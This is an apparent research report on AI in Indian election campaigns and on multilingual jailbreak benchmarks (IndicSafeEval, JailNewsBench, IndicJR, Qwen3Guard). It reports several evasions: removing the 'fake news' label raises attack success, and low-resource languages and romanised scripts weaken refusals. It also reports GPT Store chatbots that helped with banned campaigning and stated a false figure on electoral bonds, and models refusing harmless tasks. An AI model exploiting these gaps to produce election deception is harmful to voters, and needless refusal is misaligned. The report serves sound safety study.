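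In November the state's chief minister, Yogi Adityanath, said that officials had removed 12.7 million Hindu voters from the electoral roll, an estimate he said AI had helped to produce (Bajpai, 2026, *Yogi says 'used AI' to gauge alleged deletion*). Indian rolls do not record religion, so the software presumably inferred it from names. OpenAI's rules would forbid using ChatGPT for that.

Nanjappa (2026) reported in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* that intelligence agencies expected fake videos of leading politicians and were watching Uttar Pradesh particularly closely. Similar forecasts before 2024 proved too pessimistic, and this one concerns video rather than text.

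### Where a text safeguard was at stake

In early 2024, OpenAI let paying customers publish customised versions of ChatGPT in its GPT Store. Reporters at BOOM found at least eight devoted to Indian elections, although OpenAI's rules at the time banned all political campaigning. When they asked one, Election Pundit, for a BJP advertisement mocking the opposition alliance, it proposed a cookery show in which rival chefs keep changing the recipe. Another, LokSabha 2024, suggested which public figures should advertise for Modi and which for the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi. ElectionGPT drafted hashtag campaigns against the BJP's handling of the pandemic.

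A chatbot called Fraud Kejri spoke as Kejriwal and mocked him. OpenAI removed it for impersonation after BOOM reported it, and said it had also removed others that broke its campaigning rule. A week after the first test, ElectionGPT answered a similar request with a statement about staying neutral. OpenAI could evidently change what users received once it knew of the problem.

The prompts and answers that BOOM published were in English, so poor transfer to Indian languages can't explain why the chatbots complied. Most of the requests were also for advertising that was partisan but honest. OpenAI's current rules would still forbid a campaign from running such a chatbot. The more troubling answers came from chatbots meant only to provide information. One answer was that two regional parties had received nothing through electoral bonds, a former scheme for anonymous donations. The parties had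 in fact cashed bonds worth more than 12.8 billion rupees between them.

The second case was a real influence operation run by STOIC, a political campaign firm in Israel. In May 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that STOIC had used to write comments and articles for fake accounts. Most of the operation's work concerned the war in Gaza. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) reports that the network began posting comments on India early that month, in English, criticising the BJP and praising Congress. OpenAI stopped some of this activity less than 24 hours after it began.

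The models invented people for STOIC, with biographies to suit a chosen age, gender and location, but refused to supply personal information about Israelis who had commented on a trade union. The account bans, rather than refusals, ended the operation, which attracted almost no engagement except from its own accounts. None of the five operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. Refusals hindered some of them, and a few operators accidentally posted the models' refusal messages online.

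In a third case, an influencer interviewed by Daepp and colleagues said that people trying to make a hashtag trend used ChatGPT to write their captions because it produced more variety than a hired writer. If the captions were too alike, fact-checkers would notice that someone was paying for them. The purpose was to hide sponsorship and exaggerate support, but a request for twenty lively captions looks like ordinary marketing.

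The table sorts the main deployments into permitted advocacy, disputed cases and forbidden deception under OpenAI's and Anthropic's current rules. The last column lists the safeguard most likely to have stopped or changed each deployment.

| Deployment | Language | Tool | Class of request | Safeguard that could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari's lip-synced videos, 2020 | Haryanvi, English | Lip-sync program, human voice | Disputed | None in a language model |
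| Modi's translated speeches, 2024 | Eight Indian languages | Bhashini | Permitted advocacy | None needed |
| Calls in Rathore's voice, 2024 | Unclear | Voice clone that answers questions | Disputed | System prompt, account monitoring |
| Forged attacks by film stars, 2024 | Unclear | Voice and video tools | Forbidden deception | Voice maker's checks and bans |
| Varied captions for hashtags, 2024 | Unclear | ChatGPT | Forbidden deception | Account monitoring |
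| Election chatbots, 2024 | English | GPT Store | Disputed | Refusal training, review of the store |
| STOIC's comments on India, 2024 | English | OpenAI's models | Forbidden deception | Refusal training, account monitoring |
| BJP volunteers' image cards, 2025 | Unclear | ChatGPT | Disputed | Account monitoring |
| Modi in local dialects, 2025 | Unnamed dialects | Voice cloning | Disputed | Voice maker's checks and labels |
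| Congress's monkey song, 2025 | Bhojpuri | Unclear | Permitted advocacy | None needed |

Refusal training appears in only two rows of the table, and both cases were in English. No documented Indian campaign depended on whether a model refused a request in Hindi, Bhojpuri or Maithili. This is the best evidence for the view that refusals matter little, though the table contains only cases that reporters, researchers and companies found.

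### Scripts, volunteers and undetected text

Campaigns that clone voices still need a script. In 2020 the BJP had a script and a dubbing artist who could perform it in Haryanvi. By 2025, a team in Bihar could ask a chatbot for the same speech in several dialects and pass the results to a voice tool. If the speech contained a false polling date, the chatbot might be the only tool in the process with any chance of detecting it. ElevenLabs could check whether a speaker had consented to the use of their voice, but that check would not catch the wrong date.

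If a model refuses to write a false script, a party can ask a person to write it instead, which limits what any refusal can achieve in a state full of Bhojpuri speakers. However, a north Indian consultant told Daepp and colleagues that he could now work anywhere in the country, because local staff used ChatGPT to translate their messages into rough but readable English for him. A team with outsiders who depend on a model in this way would lose more if the model refused.

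Refusals also matter more for ordinary users, who have fewer ways to avoid them. Technically skilled people told the same researchers that they avoided safeguards by running open models on their own computers, which they could do in any language. During a border conflict, the AI images that circulated in India showed cartoon blood at most, which suggests that the image tools' limits had some effect on users. The BJP's workshops taught ordinary users to work with free public tools, including ChatGPT, which has built-in refusals. As more volunteers learn to use chatbots, refusals in their own languages should matter more than they did in 2020.

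Low prices add to the risk, but parties could already afford to send false notices before the price fell from 80 paise to 6 paise a message. A polling booth usually serves 700 to 800 people, so sending a notice to all 750 voters at one booth would have cost 600 rupees at the old price and would cost 45 at the new one. Chatbots may make a greater difference, since they can write a separate version for every booth, with local names and in the local language. Personal tailoring added less than a point to persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but a false notice only needs to look local, not to persuade anyone. A fact-checker may also never see a message that went to one neighbourhood.

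The low counts of AI content from 2024 also leave the question open. BOOM's 12 cases were all images or videos, as were most of the AI items in Garimella's rural sample. People can often spot a synthetic face, but neither people nor software can reliably tell whether AI wrote a short message. The hashtag captions show that some campaigners chose AI text partly for that reason. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how much text came from chatbots, and they predate the Bihar campaign by more than a year.

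AI companies can see some of what fact-checkers miss. Anthropic's report on misuse up to August 2026 covers nine influence operations, some of them from South Asia, according to WDBO, an American broadcaster. Anthropic noted that it may see an operation on Claude while its operators are still building it, which is an argument for account monitoring as much as for refusals. Payment checks can also help. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that misuse of ElevenLabs fell when it introduced a fee of about a dollar a month, because the payment tied each user to an identity. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit wrote for the World Economic Forum (2024) that ElevenLabs also banned several users the unit had reported. These measures work equally well whatever language the user writes in.

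### Effects on voters

Most claims about how well AI works in Indian campaigns come from people who sell it or use it, and the election results cannot isolate its effect. Abhishek said that dialect videos in Jharkhand "created an emotional bond" and that the BJP gained in those areas, but he did not compare them with areas that did not receive the videos. A consultant for the Janata Dal (United) estimated that the party's memes and animated advertisements reached nearly 70 million people a month, close to Bihar's whole electorate. The party's alliance with the BJP won the election, but the parties it defeated had used similar tools. In Delhi in 2020, Kejriwal's party won despite the Tiwari videos, according to an MIT page on the case.

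Dhanuraj and colleagues found no hard evidence that misinformation changed votes in 2024. Some consultants made only modest claims for their own products. One firm that surveys voters with synthetic voices told Rizwan and Srivastava that 50 to 60 percent of people either do not answer or hang up when they realise the caller is not human.

The experimental evidence on AI persuasion is mixed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) point to strong effects when people converse with a model. But a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found much smaller effects. Its setting resembles a hidden campaign more than a single laboratory conversation does, so it gives some support to those who doubt that undisclosed AI messages win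 many votes.

Labels may do little to change this. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), political messages moved readers' views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference. Older readers, however, responded less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written. A watermark on the Modi videos would have shown voters that he never gave the speeches, which is reason enough to want one, but it might not have made the videos less persuasive.

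Some evidence also comes from outside politics. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Precision Development, a non-profit organisation, tested AI-written phone advice on farmers in Karnataka. Farmers listened to slightly less of it than of advice written by people, and their recall was 6.3 percent lower. Listening dropped whether a person or a synthetic voice read the AI script, so the writing may have been the cause. The AI scripts were longer and sometimes left out practical details. A campaign that relied on AI scripts might have the same problem, although slogans contain fewer details to leave out.

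Researchers could measure the effect on votes directly. *Can we text bad politicians out of office?* (George, Ringwala and Neggers, 2026) describes a trial in Uttar Pradesh that sends texts and automated calls about candidates' criminal records to randomly chosen mobile subscribers, then compares official results from individual polling stations. The messages are not AI-generated, but the same design could test whether a cloned voice speaking Bhojpuri wins more votes than a recorded message in Hindi.

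## Whether a low rate of harmful answers shows safety or weak language ability

A model may give few harmful answers in Maithili because it refuses harmful requests, or because its Maithili is too poor to help anyone. Counting only harmful answers doesn't distinguish these cases. If safety training transfers poorly to Maithili, the model may score low despite lacking a safeguard, and a version that writes better Maithili would then give more harmful answers. If refusals do carry over between languages, a model that understands Maithili better should also refuse more reliably in it.

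### Compliance and usability

The attack success rate is the product of two numbers:

attack success = chance of complying × chance that a compliant answer is usable

Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 false polling notices in English and 100 in Maithili. In English, the model refuses 80 requests, and 18 of the 20 notices it writes are good enough to send to voters. In Maithili, it refuses only 40, but 42 of the 60 notices it writes are garbled or give no date, which leaves 18 usable ones. The attack success rate is 18 percent in both languages, although the model refuses half as often in Maithili. If the next version writes Maithili as well as it writes English and still refuses 40 of 100 requests, the rate in Maithili triples to 54 percent.

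Whether an answer is usable also depends on the user. A campaign worker who speaks Maithili could fix a clumsy notice in a minute, so poor grammar gives less protection than the formula suggests.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B had the lowest attack success rate of six models tested in Yoruba, a Nigerian language. Its rate was 1 percent because it understood almost none of the prompts. GPT-4o Mini refused 47 percent of the prompts in English but 1 percent in Yoruba.

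### Refusals in IndicSafeEval

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from *IndicSafe*, provides the largest set of figures for Indian languages. It tested five open models on persuasively worded versions of 300 questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows averages across the five models.

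| Language | Attack success | Clear refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72.3% | 14.7% |
| Marathi | 66.5% | 14.8% |
| Bengali | 66.4% | 21.8% |
| English | 66.2% | Not reported |
| Punjabi | 58.6% | 21.6% |

Punjabi looks safest here. One model, Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, accounts for all of the increase in refusals from Hindi to Punjabi. Its developers trained it mainly on Hindi and English, and it refused 55 percent of the Punjabi prompts. The other four models refused slightly less often in Punjabi than in Hindi (13.3 against 14.6 percent), yet attacks on them still succeeded less often in Punjabi, by 6 percentage points.

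The next table separates the two parts of the formula. The last two columns give successful attacks as a share of the answers that were not clear refusals.

| Model | Refused, Hindi | Refused, Punjabi | Harmful share of the rest, Hindi | Harmful share of the rest, Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 21.7% | 20.0% | 87.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 11.9% | 20.1% | 85.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.6% | 9.5% | 86.5% | 81.2% |
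| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.3% | 3.4% | 84.5% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3-Nanda-10B | 15.0% | 55.0% | 80.4% | 51.6% |

All five models gave a smaller share of harmful answers in Punjabi than in Hindi, but only two refused clearly more often. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-8B, which looks safer in Punjabi because its attack success rate was 65 percent, compared with 72 percent in Hindi, yet it hardly ever refused in Punjabi. About a quarter of its Punjabi answers got the middle score, for engaging with the request without fully meeting it.

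Mondal and colleagues also suspect that weaker Punjabi explains the lower rate. The scores fit that explanation but can't prove it, because a cautious model might also give vague answers. The Nanda model's refusals are ambiguous too, because a reply saying it can't help in Punjabi might have counted as a refusal.

The English average combines models with very different results. Attack success for Gemma3-4B was 10 points higher in English than in Hindi, while for Sarvam-M it was 18 points lower in English.

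Three of the models also answered the 300 questions in their plain wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 27 percent of them in English and 52 to 64 percent in the Indian languages, a gap that poor transfer would produce. Qwen3-8B showed almost no gap, and Gemma3-4B showed one only in Punjabi. Persuasive wording raised Llama's English rate to 67 percent, about the same as its rates in the other languages. Testing only with strong attacks can therefore miss a language gap that ordinary users would encounter.

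Native speakers checked 100 answers in each Indian language and judged 67 percent of them to be successful attacks, while Gemini judged 73 percent successful. The sample may not be typical, because Gemini's rate was 54 percent on the sampled Hindi answers, compared with 72 percent for Hindi overall, and 88 percent on the sampled Bengali answers, compared with 66 percent for Bengali overall.

### What happens when the reply is in English

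If a model's poor Punjabi lowers attack success, attack success should rise when the model is allowed to reply in English. When Mondal and colleagues tested this with Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, it rose from 68.9 to 82.2 percent. The starting figures match those of Gemma3-4B, so the test seems to have used that model alone. Attack success on the English versions of the same prompts was 88.9 percent, so changing only the language of the reply closed two-thirds of the gap between Punjabi and English.

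Larger commercial models behaved differently in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026). The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page containing material that would help. Each model decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer. In one version, the request was in English, the page was in another language, and the researchers told the model which of the two to answer in. When four commercial models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi instead of English, harmful answers rose by 12.3 points. In Hindi, the share of refusals fell by 9.9 points.

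The two results are compatible if poor Punjabi limited Gemma3-4B, while the commercial models wrote Hindi well enough for weaker refusals to show. The tasks differed, so this is only a likely explanation.

### Refusing and failing to understand

Nawal and colleagues also looked at why answers were harmless. An automated check sorted the harmless answers to translated requests into refusals and failures to do the task, and reclassified a small remainder as harmful. The table shows the results for four small and four commercial models. Igbo is another Nigerian language with little text online.

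| Models | Language | Refusals | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | English | 70.1% | 23.8% |
| Small | Hindi | 47.9% | 49.6% |
| Small | Igbo | 27.3% | 71.1% |
| Commercial | English | 90.9% | 5.5% |
| Commercial | Hindi | 92.2% | 4.5% |
| Commercial | Igbo | 65.6% | 27.8% |

Nearly all of the harmless answers in Hindi from commercial models were refusals, compared with only about half of those from small models. A program sorted the answers, and no human checked its sorting.

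In a separate test, the models had to summarise each request's harmful goal in English. The small models identified 99 percent of the goals when the request was in English, but only 10 to 48 percent in the four languages with the least text. When they understood a request in one of those languages, they answered harmfully about as often as they did in English (71.0 against 67.9 percent). When they did not understand it, the rate was 53.7 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the same requests in English. The fall in harmful answers therefore came mainly from requests the models did not understand. They still answered more than half of those requests harmfully, probably because the page they had fetched was in English and supplied the harmful material.

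Harmless questions can also reveal weak language ability, since there is no safety reason to avoid answering them. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found more off-target or incoherent answers to harmless prompts in those languages than in English. Models also refused many harmless prompts, often close to half, in both English and the African languages.

The commercial models' results weaken the view that recent models refuse about as well in Hindi as in English. They produced harmful answers to about 18 percent of requests in English and 28 percent in Hindi, counting both the decision to fetch the page and the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates were roughly 9 percent in English and 16 percent in Hindi, although it failed on less than 2 percent of direct requests in either language in Anthropic's own test. Models evidently refuse much less reliably when given a helpful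 web page, and the gap between the languages widens. Newer models have replaced all four commercial models, and 80 of the 296 requests concerned copyright.

### What the political lobbying questions ask

Political lobbying has some of the highest attack success rates in *IndicSafeEval*, ranging from 67.8 to 76.4 percent in the four Indian languages, compared with 38.7 to 50.0 percent for hate speech. Given the questions used, these rates are less alarming as evidence about political safeguards than they first appear.

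The questions come from *Do Anything Now* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each category of use that OpenAI then prohibited. One asks for a series of automated campaign emails addressing the concerns of different demographic groups. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined that question and nine others from a later study's political category. They found that a helpful answer would clearly violate OpenAI's older policy for only one of the ten questions, would be borderline for seven and would not violate it for two. Several of the questions ask whether a model *can* do something, so a model could answer "yes" without doing it.

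Under the companies' present rules, the ten questions divide as follows:

| What the questions ask for | Number | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Talking points for a speech; policy proposals for a candidate | 2 | Permitted advocacy |
| A script for calling constituents | 1 | Probably permitted if a person reads it out |
| Messages tailored to groups or individuals, including undecided voters | 4 | Disputed |
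| Bulk social media posts, a campaign chatbot or an AI system for lobbying | 3 | Disputed |

OpenAI forbids most or all of the seven disputed uses, while Anthropic allows honest versions of them. None of the ten questions asks for a lie, an invented supporter or a hidden sponsor. If the 30 lobbying questions resemble these ten, the category mostly measures whether models will help with ordinary campaigning.

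The answers to the plain questions support this reading. The three models that Mondal and colleagues tested answered, on average, 97 percent of the plain lobbying questions in English, 99 percent in Hindi and 90 percent in Punjabi. In 2023, GPT-4 had already answered 97 percent of them in English, but only 1 percent of the questions about illegal activity. In the Indian languages, attacking the three models with persuasive wording lowered their compliance from about 95 to 85 percent, which suggests there was little safeguard to get past.

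Across all five models, attack success on the persuasive lobbying prompts averages about 72 percent in both English and Hindi, so the category provides no evidence of weaker political safeguards in Hindi. The scoring may have inflated these rates. The judge was told that the model should not comply with any of the requests, so a helpful reply about honest campaign emails would count as a violation.

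The comparison with hate speech is also weak because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across categories, so one category may contain milder requests. Differences in difficulty may also explain why *IndicSafe* found many refusals on political prompts, which included false claims about politicians.

Fraud is closer to a false polling notice, because both depend on deceiving people. Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the 30 plain fraud questions in English, but 13 in Hindi and 13 in Punjabi. Qwen3-8B answered 4 in English, 3 in Hindi and 2 in Punjabi. Safeguards therefore seem to transfer poorly between languages in some small models, but the evidence for this is the fraud results, not *IndicSafeEval*'s headline political figure.

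### Fake news in 22 other languages

*JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) tested requests for political and other deception more directly. It asked nine models to turn real news articles into false ones in 22 languages, none of them Indian. It counted ungrammatical or meaningless output separately from successful attacks.

When the request was labeled as fake news, attacks succeeded 10.2 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 11.8 percent against Claude 4. Without that label, they succeeded 51.2 and 47.3 percent of the time, even though the request still included an instruction to invent details. A campaign worker who asks for a message announcing a changed polling date might therefore succeed more often without saying that the change is false. Fake news is also rare in the data that developers could use to teach refusals. It made up 0.33 percent of about 418,000 examples in seven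 publicly available safety datasets, compared with 4.2 percent for toxic content.

More capable models complied less often, but the false articles they wrote were more harmful. On plain requests, articles from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 averaged 2.7 to 3.1 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, while those from six open models averaged 2.1 to 2.5. The number of successful attacks alone would not show this difference, because a crude false article and a convincing one each count as one success.

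*JailNewsBench* is a poor guide to differences between languages. Its abstract reports weaker defences for English and American topics, but its results section reports the opposite. Its regional scores also exclude refusals and garbled answers, so they measure how harmful the remaining articles are rather than how often a model complies. Translating the material into English made output more fluent for languages such as Korean and Latvian, but did not significantly change the harmfulness scores.

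### As models learn more Bhojpuri and Maithili

If safety training transfers poorly to a language, a model becomes more dangerous as it gets better at that language. In the invented example, developers improve the model's Maithili with ordinary text but don't change its refusals, so attack success rises from 18 to 54 percent.

If refusals depend on a shared response to harm, better understanding should strengthen the weak harm signal that Aziz and colleagues found in languages with little text, and so make refusals more common. Once the model in the example refuses as often in Maithili as in English, attack success returns to 18 percent. It could rise in the meantime, though, if the model learns to write well before it learns to recognise harm reliably. A model that refuses 60 percent of requests and writes usable notices for 70 percent of the rest has an attack success rate of 28 percent.

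There is some evidence that jailbreak attacks succeed most often in languages with a moderate amount of text. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found relatively high attack success in two such languages, Arabic and Korean, for multilingual models such as Gemma3 and Qwen2. In models without official multilingual support, attacks succeeded less often in languages such as Swahili, probably because the models could not write coherently in them.

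If refusals matter little to Indian campaigns, a model that writes better Bhojpuri would mainly help them write better speeches and songs, and would add little to their ability to produce false notices.

The commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested give some support to the first prediction, since they understood far more than the small models but still produced more harmful answers in Hindi than in English. Anthropic's near-equal results for Hindi and English support the second, at least for direct requests. Under either prediction, attack success in Maithili could rise from one version of a model to the next. A rise alone wouldn't show that the model had become less likely to refuse, so a tester would need to check whether its refusal rate had fallen or its Maithili had improved.

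## What has been measured in Bhojpuri, Maithili and mixed Hindi-English

There appears to be no published test of how often models refuse requests in Bhojpuri or Maithili, or of how well they persuade voters in those languages. Any claim that a model refuses less often in Bhojpuri, or just as often, is therefore an inference. Researchers have measured more for romanised Hindi and for mixed Hindi and English, but the two main studies seem to contradict each other, and neither focuses on election deception.

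| Variety | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | Nothing on refusals; confusion with related languages in text | Refusals somewhat weaker than in Hindi, mainly in small models |
| Maithili | Nothing on refusals; exam scores for 19 models; confusion with Hindi in speech | The same as for Bhojpuri |
| Romanised Hindi | Models accept fewer harmless tasks than in Devanagari when they must answer on a form | Models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones |
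| Mixed Hindi-English | Three small models give far more harmful answers than in English | A much smaller gap in the best commercial models |

### Exam scores in Maithili

The best evidence of models' proficiency in Maithili comes from Maheshwari and colleagues, who gave 19 models 1,286 multiple-choice questions from the Maithili papers of UGC-NET, a national exam for people who want to teach at an Indian university or begin a doctorate. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The benchmark does not cover Bhojpuri, so the nearest substitute is again Rajasthani, which, like Bhojpuri, is not listed in the Eighth Schedule.

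| Model | Maithili | Rajasthani |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.4% | 40.1% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.5% | 38.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 37.4% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.6% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.4% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 31.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 31.8% |
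| Gemma-3-4B | 24.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9% | 26.3% |

Each Maithili score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so GPT-5's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 is weak evidence that it is better at Maithili. Both models clearly have some ability in Maithili, while the two smallest models in the table did no better than guessing.

These scores measure reading ability less well than they seem to, because only about a tenth of the Maithili questions test the language itself and the rest test knowledge of the subject. A fluent speaker who had never studied Maithili at university might also do badly. A model could get most of the questions wrong and still understand a request for a false polling notice, which needs only everyday words. The models also had a limit of 50 tokens per answer, and some ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or reduced. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier,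 so the best current models probably score higher.

### When software mistakes Hindi for Maithili

The speech identifier described earlier rarely confused Hindi and Maithili, but Hindi is so much more common that even a low error rate matters. If a service received clips in proportion to the number of speakers, it would get about 2,400 in Hindi for every 100 in Maithili. At its error rate of 4.7 percent, the identifier would label about 110 of the Hindi clips and at most 98 of the Maithili clips as Maithili. More than half of the clips labelled Maithili would be in Hindi.

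Maithili text collected from the web could be worse, because there are about 800 words of Hindi online for every word of Maithili. If a language identifier mislabelled only 0.5 percent of that Hindi as Maithili, the text it labelled Maithili would contain about four times as much Hindi as Maithili. The 0.5 percent is an assumption, but the calculation shows how accurate an identifier has to be before anyone can trust its Maithili label.

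A developer might check its safeguards by picking out real conversations in Maithili and counting the refusals. If half of them were actually in Hindi, a serious weakness in Maithili would look only half as large. The same could happen with Bhojpuri, although the 2018 text classifier confused it mostly with Magahi rather than Hindi.

### Guard classifiers that list both languages

Alibaba Cloud lists Maithili and Bhojpuri among the 119 languages and dialects supported by Qwen3Guard, a family of guard classifiers that anyone can download. But the training data described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) raises doubts about how well the classifiers work in these two languages.

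Alibaba's Qwen team trained the main version of Qwen3Guard on about 1.19 million examples. About 95 percent of them were in thirteen languages, including Chinese, English, Korean and Indonesian but not Hindi. The other 106 languages would average between 500 and 600 examples each, but the split was probably uneven, because the team machine-translated its examples into only 15 additional languages. Those 15 probably include all of the thirteen except Chinese and English, which would leave room for only about four of the other 106. Qwen3Guard may therefore have been trained on no safety examples in Bhojpuri or Maithili, and may rely on what its underlying model had already learned of those languages.

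The report compares English with averages for groups of less common languages, but gives no separate accuracy for Hindi, Bhojpuri or Maithili. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items that the guard flags with the share of flagged items that are harmful. A perfect score is 100.

| Size of guard (parameters) | Prompts, English | Prompts, 30 other languages | Responses, English | Responses, 8 other languages |
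|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.2 | 72.2 | 75.7 | 72.8 |
| 4 billion | 91.6 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 77.5 |
| 8 billion | 92.1 | 83.9 | 78.4 | 77.0 |

On prompts, the smallest guard scores 18 points lower outside English, and the largest scores 8 points lower. On responses, the gaps are at most 3 points. Hindi should be one of the eight languages in the last column, since the test covers 17 languages including Hindi and the report names the other nine. The small gaps on responses therefore suggest that Qwen3Guard judges answers in Hindi almost as well as in English, but an average of eight languages could hide a low score in one of them.

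Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe, and the scores above count controversial texts as unsafe. Counting them as safe lowers the largest model's score on prompts from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 83.9 to 43.9 in the 30 other languages. A service that chose this looser setting to avoid blocking ordinary political talk would lose far more protection in those languages than in English.

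None of these scores covers Indian politics, and a guard that does well on general safety prompts can do poorly on political ones. The Qwen team tested several guards in Chinese on general safety prompts and politically sensitive ones. WildGuard, an American guard, scored 82.0 on the general prompts and 17.8 on the political ones. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, scored 87.2 and 48.3. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 88 or higher on both. The Qwen team wrote the political test itself, so some of the difference may reflect what a Chinese company considers harmful. Still, a guard that is accurate on violence and drugs in Hindi might miss a false rumour about a candidate in Bihar.

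Qwen3Guard's political category covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures. A false polling date probably fits that description, but two hundred comments from invented villagers may not, even in English. A service that used the guard to enforce Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules would need to add a check for fake supporters.

Other developers claim less than Alibaba. The ten Indian languages in *IndicGuard*'s training data do not include Bhojpuri or Maithili, but its developers also tested it on other languages missing from that data, including Dogri, Konkani and Sanskrit, and concluded that its performance carries over to them. Dogri is a useful comparison for Maithili because both are related to Hindi, use Devanagari and have little text online. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that Amazon's guardrails are ineffective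 in unsupported languages. It also distinguishes languages for which Amazon tuned and tested the underlying models from those for which it only tested them. Alibaba's list makes no such distinction, so a customer can't tell whether anyone tested the guard in Bhojpuri.

### Closeness to Hindi and scarcity of text

Whether closeness to Hindi helps refusals in Bhojpuri and Maithili more than scarcity of text harms them has to be inferred from other languages.

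The exam scores don't establish whether models do better in languages closer to Hindi. Dogri, which is related to Hindi, and Bodo, a language of north-eastern India in the same family as Tibetan, both use Devanagari and each have less than a million words in FineWeb2. The 19 models averaged 36.4 percent in Dogri and 28.9 percent in Bodo, which is not far above guessing. This difference is consistent with closeness to Hindi helping, but the Santali result is not. Santali is unrelated to Hindi, has its own alphabet and has about as little text as Bodo, yet the models averaged 35.7 percent in it, higher than their 33.5 percent in Maithili. Each language also had its own exam, so some exams may have been easier than others.

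Refusal tests are more relevant. Bhojpuri and Maithili are closer to Hindi than Sinhala is, so the small models that Aziz and colleagues tested would probably refuse harmful prompts in them at rates between those for Hindi and Sinhala. Llama-3.1-8B would then refuse between 41 and 67 percent of harmful prompts, and Gemma-2-9B between 67 and 93 percent. These ranges are inferences, and a day of testing with a native speaker could prove them wrong.

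Some models might even refuse more often in Bhojpuri than in Hindi. Llama-3-Nanda-10B refused far more often in both Punjabi and Bengali than in Hindi, and in Bengali it refused almost 60 percent of persuasive harmful prompts, according to Mondal and colleagues. Punjabi and Bengali have their own scripts, which may have caused the extra refusals, and this wouldn't affect Bhojpuri when it is written in the same script as Hindi, as it usually is. But an Indian company that adapts a model to Hindi shouldn't assume the model will behave the same way in related languages.

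When a harmful request is direct, a language's closeness to Hindi probably affects large commercial models more than the scarcity of its data. These models refuse direct requests in Hindi about as often as in English, and the exam scores suggest they can follow at least some Maithili. Scarcity should matter more when the harmful purpose depends on a local word or custom, such as the false demand for a caste certificate at the polling station. A model may process the Hindi word for "certificate" correctly and still not recognise a Bhojpuri nickname for the caste that the message is meant to frighten.

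No measurements so far indicate whether refusals are weaker in Bhojpuri or in Maithili. Maithili has the advantage of translated training text. Web collections may label some Bhojpuri text as Hindi, but a model could still learn from it because training doesn't require correct language labels.

### Romanised Hindi

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, with prompts in different scripts. In the main part of the study, each model had to fill in a short form saying whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and why. A program read the forms, so the study did not need a model judge. The table shows how often the program recorded a successful attack, averaged across the models.

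| Script | All 12 languages | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Latin letters | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| Mixed scripts | 48.8% | 50.5% |

These figures make romanised Hindi look much safer than Hindi in Devanagari, but the tasks behind them were harmless. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and surrounded them with wording meant to pressure a model into dropping its restrictions. One published example contains two sentences in Odia about how a door protects a house. The model agreed to do the task, and the program counted this as a successful attack.

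A lower success rate in romanised Hindi therefore means that the models agreed to fewer harmless tasks. They may have refused the others or abstained, and the difference matters because the program also recorded badly completed forms as abstentions. Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, had a success rate of 96 percent even though it abstained 85 percent of the time, so that rate must exclude abstentions. If the comparison between scripts also excludes them, the drop for romanised text reflects over-refusal, meaning outright refusals of harmless tasks.

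The form itself also made most models more likely to refuse. GPT-4o refused 65 percent of harmless tasks on the form even without the pressure wording, but none when it could answer freely. People who type to a chatbot in romanised Hindi don't ask it to fill in a form first, so the scores may not reflect how it would respond to them.

The size of the drop also varied by model. Averaged across the 12 languages, romanising the text lowered the success rate by 64 points for Gemma 2 9B and by 9 points for GPT-4o, and made no difference for Sarvam 1. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the effect mainly to how models split romanised words into tokens. They report correlations of about 0.3, which would account for roughly a tenth of the variation.

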